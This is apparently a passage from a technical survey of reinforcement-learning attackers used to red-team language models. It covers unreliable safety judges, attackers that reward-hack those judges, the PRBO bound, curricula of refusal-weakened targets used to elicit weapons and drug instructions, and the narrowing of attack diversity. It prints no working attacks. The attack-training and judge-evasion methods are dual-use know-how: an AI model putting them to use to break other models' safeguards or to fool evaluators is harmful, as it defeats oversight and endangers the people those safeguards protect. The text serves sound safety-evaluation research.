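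Errors like these can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, which makes Haiku the more vulnerable model. Disagreements between judges can also fall mostly in one direction. In *REPRO* (2026), GPT-4 and the smaller Qwen3-8B gave different verdicts on 60 responses, and GPT-4 recorded the success in 54 of them, so switching to GPT-4 would have raised the reported success rate without any change in the attacks.

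*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the bleakest assessment. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models and kept only responses that scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT, a 2024 judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. People then rated 6,642 of these responses on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted partial compliance or worse as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 responses (22%) were harmful. The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages, but it also reports that ratings become less common toward the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.

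The researchers then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, correctly classified as few as 45% of one model's responses to unmodified requests. Both Bullwinkel and colleagues and Ziakas and colleagues rely on this classifier for their final success rates.

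StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge, so these figures don't mean that judges are guessing about responses in general. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and a judge gets all of them right, but it is right on only 55% of the other 50. Its overall accuracy would be about 98%, which would look excellent in a validation test. But the judge would be little help in deciding which of those 50 responses were real successes, and the success rate depends on those decisions.

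The judges' scores also showed no consistent relationship with the human ratings, which suggests that graded rewards based on such scores may be unreliable. The selection of responses again limits this conclusion, because a judge that can't rank suspicious responses might still rank a partial answer above a flat refusal. That distinction may be more useful early in a search.

Earlier studies suggest why judges fail. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025 that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. In the same year, Panfilov and colleagues found that some models respond to harmful requests with deceptive text that only sounds harmful, which safety classifiers wrongly label as harmful. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether a reply complied but ignored whether its content was correct, so a stricter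 standard that also checked correctness would have left even fewer real successes.

### When one judge both trains and grades

Suppose a share $h$ of an attacker's attempts draw harmful replies. The judge passes a share $t$ of the harmful replies and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The measured success rate is

$$m=h\,t+(1-h)\,f.$$

Training on the judge's verdicts raises $m$. The attacker can draw more harmful replies, which increases $h$, or find prompts whose harmless replies the judge marks as harmful, which increases $f$. A value of $f$ from before training is no longer reliable, because the attacker now writes different prompts.

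The toy example can also include a family D of attacks that never draw a harmful reply, though the judge wrongly marks 70% of the replies as harmful. The untrained attacker tries D once in 1,000 attempts, so D adds 0.07 percentage points to the measured success rate. A human who checks 200 random replies has an 82% chance of seeing none from D. If training maximizes only the judge's verdict, the highest-scoring attacker uses D every time, which gives a measured success rate of 70% and a real rate of zero.

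A strong KL penalty would prevent this, since D is so rare at the start. A complete shift to D has a divergence of log(1,000), or about 6.9. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty reduces the reward for that shift from 0.70 to 0.01, well below the 0.30 that remains for a complete shift to family A. At $\beta=0.01$, the shift to D has the higher reward, 0.63 compared with 0.57 for A. Ziakas and colleagues trained without a KL penalty to save computation.

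When the same judge supplies the training reward and evaluates the trained attacker, the success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marked as successful. This rate is evidence about the target model only after someone has checked the judge's accuracy on the trained attacker's own attempts.

An attacker can exploit a judge without any training by making repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success and its errors are independent, 1,000 failed attempts at a goal have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal. In one comparison, the method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false successes and the lowest afterward.

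### Testing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to grade the attacker with a judge that was not used in training. Ziakas and colleagues trained with Llama Guard and graded with other judges, and they treat the high success rates as evidence against reward hacking.

That argument depends on different judges making different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on 54% of responses overall, but on only 17% of those that the other three judges all got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the two figures would have been about the same.

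A separate judge can also have a weaker standard. One of the measures in *Red-Bandit* counts an attack as successful whenever the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Ziakas and colleagues left out verdicts by GPT-4o because they thought it often labeled successful attacks as safe. In their example, the prompt asked for a plan to steal a car, and the reply described how to research vehicle theft and its prevention, with steps such as gathering data and looking for patterns. GPT-4o's verdict is easy to defend, since the quoted text contains no method of stealing a car.

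Comparing two judges also requires having them grade the same responses. The best attacker trained by Padmakumar and colleagues succeeded 85% of the time on familiar goals and 29% of the time on new ones. A larger judge graded attempts at the familiar goals using the questions from training, while garak's detectors graded attempts at the new goals. Because the goals and the judges both changed, the drop could come from either.

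Combining several judges has brought little improvement. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote among three language models was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the best of the three alone. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Narrower questions look more promising, but the evidence is thin. Beutel and colleagues describe their evidence that specific questions reduce reward hacking as anecdotal. Padmakumar and colleagues saw no significant reward hacking after they replaced garak's detectors with five yes-or-no questions for each goal. But they also began training on many goals at once and gave the attacker more detailed instructions, so the questions may not be the only reason. A narrow question also needs enough weight in the reward, as the neglected questions in Beutel and colleagues' experiment show. Reporting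 success on each part of the reward separately, as they did, makes such neglect visible.

Another option is to test only goals on which judges do well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept 41 such goals out of 100, but this raised the judges' average accuracy to only 70%. Testing only those goals would also miss a model's failures on the other 59.

Human audit is the most direct check, and testers can keep it affordable by labeling a random sample. If people confirm a share $q$ of the successes that the judge recorded, and find that a share $r$ of the replies it rejected were in fact harmful, the corrected success rate is

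$$h=m\,q+(1-m)\,r.$$

If the measured success rate is 40%, and raters confirm 60% of the successes and overturn 2% of the rejections, the corrected rate is about 25%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects only for false successes because its raters saw no rejected responses. If $q$, the share of recorded successes that raters confirm, is 60%, labeling 100 of them would estimate it to within about ten percentage points. The sample has to come from the trained attacker, and testers need a new one after each substantial round of training because the attacker may have found another of the judge's mistakes.

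## Finding a signal when almost every attempt fails

When a target answers every attack with the same refusal, graded scores are no more useful than pass-or-fail ones, even though some attacks may be much closer to working than others. One attack might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply and another a 1 in a million chance, but a tester who samples 16 replies to each will see 32 refusals more than 99.8% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/*n*, the average of *n* samples is almost always zero, so it can't be used to tell one tiny probability from another.

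Rates this low matter because people use language models at such a large scale. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation might cover only thousands of examples. A failure that occurs once in a million replies would not appear in most tests of that size, but would happen about a thousand times in a billion replies.

When almost every attempt fails, researchers have two main ways to get a signal. They can change the score so that it estimates how likely a harmful reply is without needing one to occur, or they can let the attacker practice on weaker versions of the target first. A third source of signal is pairwise comparison. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses a language model to estimate whether each new attempt is more promising than the best one so far, even if both failed.

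### Scoring replies the target almost never gives

One such score is the likelihood that the target gives a single harmful reply chosen in advance, described in the previous section. But a behavior can take many forms, and the target may be much more likely to misbehave in words that the testers didn't choose.

In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, introduced the *propensity bound* (PRBO), a reward that covers many possible replies. It builds on *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, in which Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attackers to search for prompts that bring out a specified behavior. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's research, that the reward for very rare behaviors was too sparse, so the lab began sampling replies from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward.

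The attacker writes a prompt $x$, and the proposal model, which shows the behavior readily, writes a reply $y$. A judge scores the reply. The target computes the probability $p(y\mid x)$ that it would have written exactly that reply, and the proposal model computes its own probability $q(y\mid x)$. The reward combines the judge's score with the difference between $\log p(y\mid x)$ and $\log q(y\mid x)$.

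The mathematics is easiest for a yes-or-no behavior. Let $B$ be the set of replies that show it, and let the proposal model be able to write any reply in $B$ and no others. The chance that the target misbehaves is

$$P(B\mid x)=\sum_{y\in B}p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right].$$

*Jensen's inequality* says that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The average of 1/100 and 1/10,000, for instance, has a natural logarithm of −5.3, while their logarithms average −6.9. Applied to the equation above, the inequality gives

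$$\log P(B\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the quantity testers want, and they can estimate it without the target ever misbehaving. For a graded behavior, let the judge's score $S$ be zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise, and let $\lambda$ set its weight. The same argument gives

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

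The left side counts a perfect match as 1 and a weaker one as a fraction, so Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*, describes PRBO as a bound on both how often and how much the replies meet the criteria.

A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million will almost never appear in 16 samples, but the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −9.2 and −13.8. The gap of 4.6 is the same as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. An attacker rewarded on log probability can therefore earn steadily more as a failure becomes more likely, long before one appears in a sample.

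Transluce used PRBO on open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that some encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The method requires the probability that the target model assigns to text written by another model. Anyone with the weights can compute this, but a service that returns only finished replies doesn't provide it.

### When the bound is loose

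For a yes-or-no behavior, the gap between the true value and the bound has an exact form:

$$\log P(B\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,B)\big).$$

The gap is zero if the proposal model generates harmful replies in the same proportions as the target's rare harmful replies, and it widens as the two models' styles diverge.

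A loose bound can rank prompts in the wrong order. For example, one prompt might make the target misbehave once in 10,000 replies, with nine in ten of those misbehaving replies in a style that the proposal model never uses. The bound covers only the remaining tenth, so it can be no higher than log(1/100,000), or −11.5. A second prompt might work half as often, once in 20,000 replies, but always in the proposal model's style, so its bound can reach −9.9. The search would then rank the second prompt higher, although it is less effective.

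Long replies make the problem worse because the mismatch adds up with every token. If the proposal model's wording lowers the bound by only 0.02 per token on a natural-log scale, a 650-token reply lowers it by 13, so the bound understates the probability by a factor of more than 400,000. A proposal model that is a lightly modified copy of the target should have a smaller mismatch than an unrelated one.

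*BLOOM-WILT* describes a related method that samples replies from the target itself, adjusting the sampling to favor replies that would be more likely if someone had asked the target for the behavior. The method needs no fine-tuning, and it beat a baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of target and behavior. It also overturned an earlier safety ranking of the models, so some of the apparent differences between them may have come from how well the search worked.

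A poorly chosen weight $\lambda$ can also reward the attacker for not testing the target at all. Suppose the judge's scores run from −100 to 0 and $\lambda$ is 1.1. A harmful reply that gets the top score but has a log-likelihood 150 lower under the target than under the proposal model receives a reward of −150. A harmless prompt to which both models give the same innocent answer receives a higher reward, −110, because it gets the worst score but no likelihood penalty.

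A later version of PRBO also scores a reply sampled directly from the target, for which the two likelihoods cancel. It takes the higher of the two rewards and subtracts log 2. The subtraction keeps the result a valid lower bound, since the average of two positive estimates is at least half the larger one. In the example, a refusal from the target earns −110, so both prompts now score about −110.7. The harmless prompt no longer earns a higher reward, but the attacker again has no signal to learn from.

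### Practicing on weaker targets

The other approach keeps the score unchanged and makes the target easier to break. The attacker trains against a weakened version until it succeeds often enough to learn, then moves to a stronger one. Researchers call this sequence of targets a *curriculum*. Yin and colleagues' attackers made no progress with direct training but succeeded with a curriculum.

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) made three weakened copies of the target by partly undoing its safety training, then trained the attacker against them from weakest to strongest. An attack earned reward only if the judge recorded a success, with a bonus if it differed from others in its group. Reward rose steadily with this curriculum, but not when they trained the attacker on the full-strength target instead, where it was too sparse.

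That comparison is weaker than it looks because the attacker in the curriculum earned its rewards against weakened models, which would partly explain its higher and steadier curve. A fair test would compare both attackers on the full-strength target, but the ablation reports only rewards during training. The finished attacker averaged a 65% success rate on eight ordinary models, compared with 52% for the best competing method, so some of what it learned carried over. But it had also trained on examples of earlier attacks, so this result doesn't isolate the curriculum's contribution.

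### A curriculum, PRBO and direct training compared

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi et al., 2026) provides the most informative comparison. A 9-billion-parameter attacker tried to get Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b to give usable instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives or illegal drugs. The judge checked each reply for relevance and accuracy, then scored it from 0 to 100 based on how many of six criteria it met. The reward was therefore graded, but every refusal scored zero.

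To build the curriculum, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the target until it rarely refused. They could then apply the change in weights to the original model at any strength. The attacker first trained against the full-strength version. Whenever a group of 64 attacks averaged at least 60, the strength dropped by 20 percentage points, until the attacker faced the unmodified target. The researchers compared this curriculum with PRBO, which used the refusal-weakened copy as the proposal model, and with direct training against the unmodified target.

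In the first experiments, each attacker trained on a single behavior. Burzyński and colleagues chose behaviors that the target could show but almost never did. An attacker without reinforcement learning had no full successes in about 5,100 attempts on the unmodified target, so its full-success rate was probably below 0.06%. Against a weakened copy of the target, it usually succeeded within 16 attempts. In later experiments, one attacker trained on eight randomly chosen behaviors at once, and the researchers tested it on 39 others.

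The table gives the share of single attempts that met every criterion on the unmodified target, averaged over behaviors and three training runs.

| Training | Target | Direct | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard behavior | Gemma | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| One hard behavior | Gemma with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| One hard behavior | gpt-oss | 4% | under 1% | 45% |
| Eight behaviors | Gemma | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
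| Eight behaviors | gpt-oss | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

On single hard behaviors, the curriculum had the highest average success in all 12 combinations of behavior and target setup, but those averages ranged from under 1% to 61%, and some runs against Gemma found nothing. Direct training produced zeros even though its attackers, unlike those in the other two methods, had extra preparation to stop them from refusing to write test prompts.

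The ranking of the methods changes when the attacker trains on eight behaviors. PRBO does best against both targets, and against gpt-oss even direct training slightly beats the curriculum, probably because some of the eight behaviors were easy. Transluce researchers had earlier suggested that a mixed set of behaviors acts as a natural curriculum, because an attacker can apply what it learns on the easy ones to the hard ones. Another set of single-behavior runs against gpt-oss is consistent with this explanation. On three easier behaviors, direct training succeeded on 86% to 91% of attempts, which left little room for a curriculum to improve on it. On a fourth, direct training succeeded on 0% of attempts and the curriculum on 71%.

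PRBO's failure on single behaviors is harder to explain. In 40 of 48 such runs, the attacker never stopped refusing to write test prompts and never had a full success. Burzyński and colleagues tried two remedies on one behavior. Preparing the attacker not to refuse removed the refusals, but only one run in three then succeeded, on 7.8% of attempts. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 produced no successes.

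The weight on the judge's score may be part of the reason. Before the main experiments, Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker at each of 17 PRBO settings. Fifteen attackers had no full successes, one had a full success rate of 0.8%, and one, with $\lambda$ at 1.1, had a rate of 19.9%. They used that last setting afterward, although one run isn't enough to tell whether the setting was better or the result was luck. They also counted the likelihood of every token in the reply, whereas Transluce's version had a limit of 64 tokens. With long replies, the likelihood penalty could easily outweigh the judge's score and leave most prompts tied, as in the earlier example. Nobody has tested this explanation. The results are better evidence that PRBO is sensitive to its settings than that it can't work on one behavior.

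The same model, gpt-oss, supplied the training reward, graded the results and served as one of the targets. Five other judges agreed with its verdicts on 78% to 90% of a sample of replies. When gpt-oss judged the same replies twice, its two sets of verdicts matched on 93%. All five judges were stricter than gpt-oss about replies written by gpt-oss, so the success rates for that target are probably too high. Most were more lenient than gpt-oss about Gemma's replies. These disagreements are too small to explain the gap between 45% and under 1%, but the gaps of a few points in the table's last row could easily depend on the judge.

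The methods also need different access to the target model. PRBO needs only the target's probabilities, if a suitable proposal model is available, while this kind of curriculum requires modifying the target's weights. The target's developer can do that, but an outside tester usually can't unless the weights are public. A run on one behavior cost about $50 in computing, and a run on eight cost about $200.

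### Does the progress carry over?

PRBO and curricula both rest on the assumption that attacks that do better on the substitute, whether a bound or a weaker model, are closer to working on the real target. The toy example shows how this can fail. On the strengthened target from earlier, families A, B and C succeed 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.05% of the time. If their rates on a weakened copy are 80%, 80% and 90%, an attacker that maximizes its success on the copy will use only C. Its success rate on the real target then falls from 0.145% before training to 0.05%, about a third of what it was.

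Intermediate targets can correct such a mistake if the attacker still tries A and B often enough to learn that they have become the better choice. The targets also have to be close enough together. Burzyński and colleagues tested this on a single behavior with three runs per setting. When they used only one version between the weakest copy and the real target, all three attackers reached the real target and then failed on it. With four or nine versions in between, scores were consistently high. Moving on too early was also risky. When they lowered the required average score from 60 to 20, one of the three runs stalled before it reached the real target.

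An attacker's skills can fail to transfer between ordinary models too. After extra training against Llama 2, Guo and colleagues' attacker succeeded 3.8% more often on that model but 4.3% less often on Llama 3. These changes are small and could be random variation, but they give no reason to assume that training against one model helps against its successor.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes blending the next-token predictions of a refusal-weakened model with those of the original. The logarithm of the probability that the blended model complies with a given harmful prompt was roughly linear in the original model's share of the blend, except where compliance was nearly certain. If a prompt succeeds 10% of the time when the original's share is 50% and 1% of the time when it is 70%, extending the line gives about 1 success in 3,200 on the original model. The slope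 can differ between prompts, so two prompts with the same success rate on the refusal-weakened model may have very different rates on the original. Measuring each prompt at several blends is therefore safer than relying on its success rate at one.

The clearest sign that a curriculum has failed would be that the attacker masters the weaker versions of the target but does no better on the unmodified target than an attacker that skipped them, given the same total number of queries. If the curriculum ends with the unmodified target, this failure is visible without a separate test, because the reward falls at the last step and never recovers.

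PRBO can hide the problem for longer, since the reward may keep rising while the target refuses everything. Sampling can still test the bound. If the bound for a yes-or-no behavior is −9.2, the target should misbehave at least once in 10,000 replies on average, and 30,000 samples would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. Because the inequality is a theorem, 30,000 straight refusals would suggest that the bound was badly estimated or that the judge had counted harmless replies as harmful.

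In *WeirdChat*, a catalog of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in open-weight models, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report that automated searches often exploit gaps in the judge's rubric, especially when a behavior is hard to elicit. For example, their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people review what the search found and revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels. They then sampled many new replies to each kind of prompt to measure how often the model misbehaved. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%.

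## Why rewarding success alone narrows the attacks

Once some attacks succeed, training on their success tends to make new attacks more alike. The search may then settle on a few kinds of attack without finding others that work, a problem called *premature convergence*. Perez and colleagues saw this problem in a trained attacker in 2022, in the form of mode collapse.

Narrowing is sometimes justified. If families B and C in the toy example almost never worked, an attacker that used only A would miss very little. At the rates in the example, the same attacker misses B, which succeeds half the time. Its success rate is 60% in both cases, so testers can't tell from that figure whether the narrowing was justified. They have to try attacks that the attacker has stopped writing. If those attacks often work, the narrowing was premature. If they all fail, it may have been justified, although an untried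 kind of attack could still work.

### The best attacker under a KL penalty

The earlier calculation compared an attacker that shifts completely to A with one that never changes. The best attacker is usually a mixture, and its proportions follow from the training objective. Let $r(x)$ be the average reward of prompt $x$ over the target's possible replies. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)},$$

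while the probabilities $\pi(x)$ must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, a constant that enforces the constraint. At the maximum, the derivative for every prompt is zero:

$$r(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+1\right)+\mu=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives the best attacker,

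$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An attack's share is therefore proportional to its starting share times an exponential of its reward. For any two attacks, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\;e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}.$$

The table applies the formula to the toy example and, as before, treats each family as a single choice.

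| KL weight $\beta$ | Family A | Family B | Family C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 15% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 47% | 27% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 51% | 3% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 29% | 0.02% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 2% | almost 0 | 60% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the mixture earns about 0.38 after the penalty, compared with 0.30 for a complete shift to A. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the success rate by less than three percentage points and cuts B's share from 29% to 2%. This improves the measure that training maximizes, but for a team that wants to know how its model fails, the small gain does not justify nearly eliminating B.

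*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because it keeps the probability of every option the reference model might choose above zero. The best attacker does keep these probabilities above zero, but they can be too small to matter. At $\beta=0.01$, B's share is about 1 in 7,300, and a batch of 1,536 attacks has an 81% chance of containing none from B. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse to the objective itself. At the low penalties common in practice, the best solution is already concentrated on one kind of output, so a better training algorithm would only reach that solution more reliably.

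### Grades among successful attacks

Graded rewards are useful because they rank failed attacks, but they also rank successful ones. Suppose two attacks are equally common at the start and draw harmful replies that score 0.95 and 0.90. A pass-or-fail reward with a pass mark of 0.5 gives both the same reward. With a graded reward and $\beta=0.01$, the best attacker uses the higher-scoring attack about 148 times as often ($e^{0.05/0.01}$). At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is only about 1.6.

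GRPO can sharpen the preference further. If all 16 attacks in a group succeed, half scoring 0.95 and half 0.90, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had failed.

The preference would be useful if replies that scored 0.95 were reliably more harmful than those that scored 0.90, but a gap that small could also come from a judge that gives slightly higher scores to longer replies or a certain format. Random scoring errors mostly average out over many replies, but a consistent bias doesn't, and the exponential amplifies it until nearly all the attacks are ones that the judge overrates.

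One compromise is to cap the reward, so that failed attacks keep their different scores and all successful attacks get the same score. This preserves the signal when success is rare and removes the 148-to-1 preference between the two replies. However, the reward no longer favors attacks that cause severe failures in the target model over those that cause mild ones.

### Why pass-or-fail rewards narrow the search too

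A capped or binary reward gives every successful reply the same score, but attacks still differ in how often they succeed. If one attack works on 95% of replies and another on 90%, their average binary rewards are 0.95 and 0.90, and the formula gives the same 148-to-1 preference for the first as before.

With binary rewards, all working attacks earn the same reward on average only if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails, as when the target always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Suppose that 60% of the prompts in family A, 50% in B and 5% in C always work, and the rest never do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best attacker approaches the *filtered model*, which is the untrained attacker with its failures removed. The untrained attacker's successes come from A, B and C in the ratio 30 to 75 to 40,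 so the filtered attacker would use A 21% of the time, B 52% and C 28%. It would succeed on every attempt without collapsing onto any one family.

Even this ideal attacker favors the same working attacks as the untrained one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that training doesn't change the relative probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs, even with a lower $\beta$. If the untrained attacker writes one working attack a thousand times less often than another, the filtered attacker does too.

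Actual training also tends to miss the ideal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an early lead tends to grow. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of attack $i$, and let $a_i$ be the difference between its reward and the average reward. In a simplified model where the attacker chooses from a fixed list of attacks and there is no KL penalty, the ratio between two attacks changes over training time $t$ according to

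$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because a common attack turns up more often in each batch and so gets more reinforcement. Suppose two attacks always work, the attacker tries one 10% of the time and the other 5%, and everything else it tries fails. Both working attacks have the same $a_i$, but the more common one gets twice as much reinforcement. If all the failures count as a single option, the ratio between the two attacks grows from 2 to 1 to about 7 to 1 by the time 90% of attempts succeed, and to about 21 to 1 at 99%. Which attack comes to dominate can depend solely on which one the attacker happened to write more often at the start.

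Sinha and colleagues conclude that the leading attack eventually takes all the probability. When rewards are equal, however, $a_i$ shrinks toward zero as failures disappear. This slows the attack's growth, so a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of total collapse. In one of their tests, a model moved around a grid with four equally rewarding regions. After GRPO training, the model put most of its probability on one region, even with an extra reward for randomness.

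Dymetman identifies another obstacle: a model may be unable to represent the filtered model. In the example, there are 27 possible three-symbol strings, and the nine whose first and last symbols match are valid. A model that chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it cannot follow this rule in general, but it can satisfy the rule by repeating a single symbol. At $\beta=0.2$, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat one symbol, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. Other models with the same limitation came much closer to the filtered model, but they produced more invalid strings, so the objective ranked them lower. Real attackers are far more flexible, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction for them.

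Because GRPO compares each reward with the group average, training can also make an effective type of attack less common. At the start of the toy example, the average reward is 0.145 and attacks from B have an average advantage of about +1.0, so training makes them more common. Suppose A later accounts for 90% of attempts and B for the other 10%. The average reward is now 0.59, and B's average advantage is about −0.18. Training then makes B less common, although it still works half the time.

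### Two studies of a narrowing attacker

Tava's two studies from November 2026 follow this process in detail. The first, which illustrated the red-teaming loop earlier, used a binary reward. The target always produced its most likely next word, so each version of it had essentially one reply to each prompt. The KL weight was 0.005, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of at most about 0.0025 in the formula for the best attacker, because GRPO divides rewards by a standard deviation that is at most 0.5 when rewards are binary.

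To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests it had not trained on. An embedding model converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. Tava then divided this average by the untrained attacker's average to get the share of diversity the attacker had kept after training.

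After 24 updates, diversity in the three runs had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its original level, while the share of requests on which the first attack beat the original target had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Diversity initially rose in two runs, peaking at 1.41 and 1.66 times the original level, and first fell below 0.75 in all three between updates 10 and 12. One broad family of tactics grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the final update, its share ranged from 32% in one run to 79% in another, so the runs lost similar amounts of diversity but ended with different mixes of tactics.

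Tava decided to end the runs after seeing that diversity had already fallen, so the reported uncertainty is too small. The final measurements, taken after that decision, still showed the decline, but they used the same attackers and the same requests.

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause by comparing three setups over 24 iterations. One kept retraining the target, as in the first study. Another froze the target, and the third retrained it but halved the attacker's learning rate. The success rates in the table are the shares of individual attacks that worked on the original target.

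| Setup | Diversity at iteration 12 | Diversity at iteration 24 | Success at iteration 12 | Success at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Retrained target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Retrained target, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker trained at half the learning rate kept the most diversity partly because it had learned less. When Tava compared the setups at checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average diversity was 0.93 with the retrained target, 0.75 at half the learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen target. Each average covers only one to four checkpoints.

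The study also provides some evidence that the attacker converged too early. Late in training, 80% to 92% of the attacks in the two full-rate setups began with the same four words. In the last six iterations, these attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the retrained target, compared with 52% for attacks that began differently. Against the frozen target, the rates were 60% and 47%. The attacker had nearly abandoned attacks that worked about half the time, much as the toy attacker abandons B. But attacks with different opening words may use the same underlying tactic, so these results don't show how many distinct weaknesses the attacker left unexploited.

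### Six possible causes

Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing. One of them, a limit on how many attacks each update could use, can't account for it. Each update used at most 512 attacks, chosen at random from those with a nonzero advantage, so an unlucky selection could have skewed the training. But the selected attacks were almost exactly as varied as all the valid attacks for the same requests, with a ratio between 0.98 and 1.01.

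Very large updates may also have sped up the early narrowing by pushing the attacker into a narrow region from which it was slow to return, since the frozen-target run had both the largest early update and the fastest decline in diversity. But they can't be the main cause, because the half-rate attacker had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its diversity.

Part of the drop is a measurement effect, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings and the average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final figures rose to 0.57 for the frozen target, 0.68 for the retrained one and 0.84 for the half-rate run. This adjustment removes almost half of the apparent loss in the half-rate run but much less in the others.

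Freezing the target increased the narrowing, while retraining it delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it. The narrowing therefore does not seem to come mainly from the target learning to refuse most attacks, which would leave only a few that still work.

The remaining two explanations complement each other. Some attacks succeed more often than others even against a frozen target, so any search that follows success will tend toward them. In all three setups, an attack was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack in the previous batch had succeeded. The reward may then amplify this difference. Successful attacks were already less varied than the rest at the first iteration, as they were in all 72 updates of the earlier runs. Training on success therefore favors a narrower set of attacks than the attacker currently produces, and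 each batch starts from the result of the last one.

The advantages changed as the toy example predicts. In the retrained-target run, attacks with the most common opening had positive average advantages between iterations 9 and 14. From iteration 17 on, their average was near zero, while attacks without that opening averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 through iteration 21.

Training apparently reduced diversity by much more than removing failures alone would have. In the frozen-target run, the successful attacks in each of the first 12 batches had between 79% and 92% of the spread of all valid attacks. An attacker that kept only its successes, in their original proportions, should therefore have lost at most about a fifth of its diversity, but the actual attacker lost almost half. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of requests.

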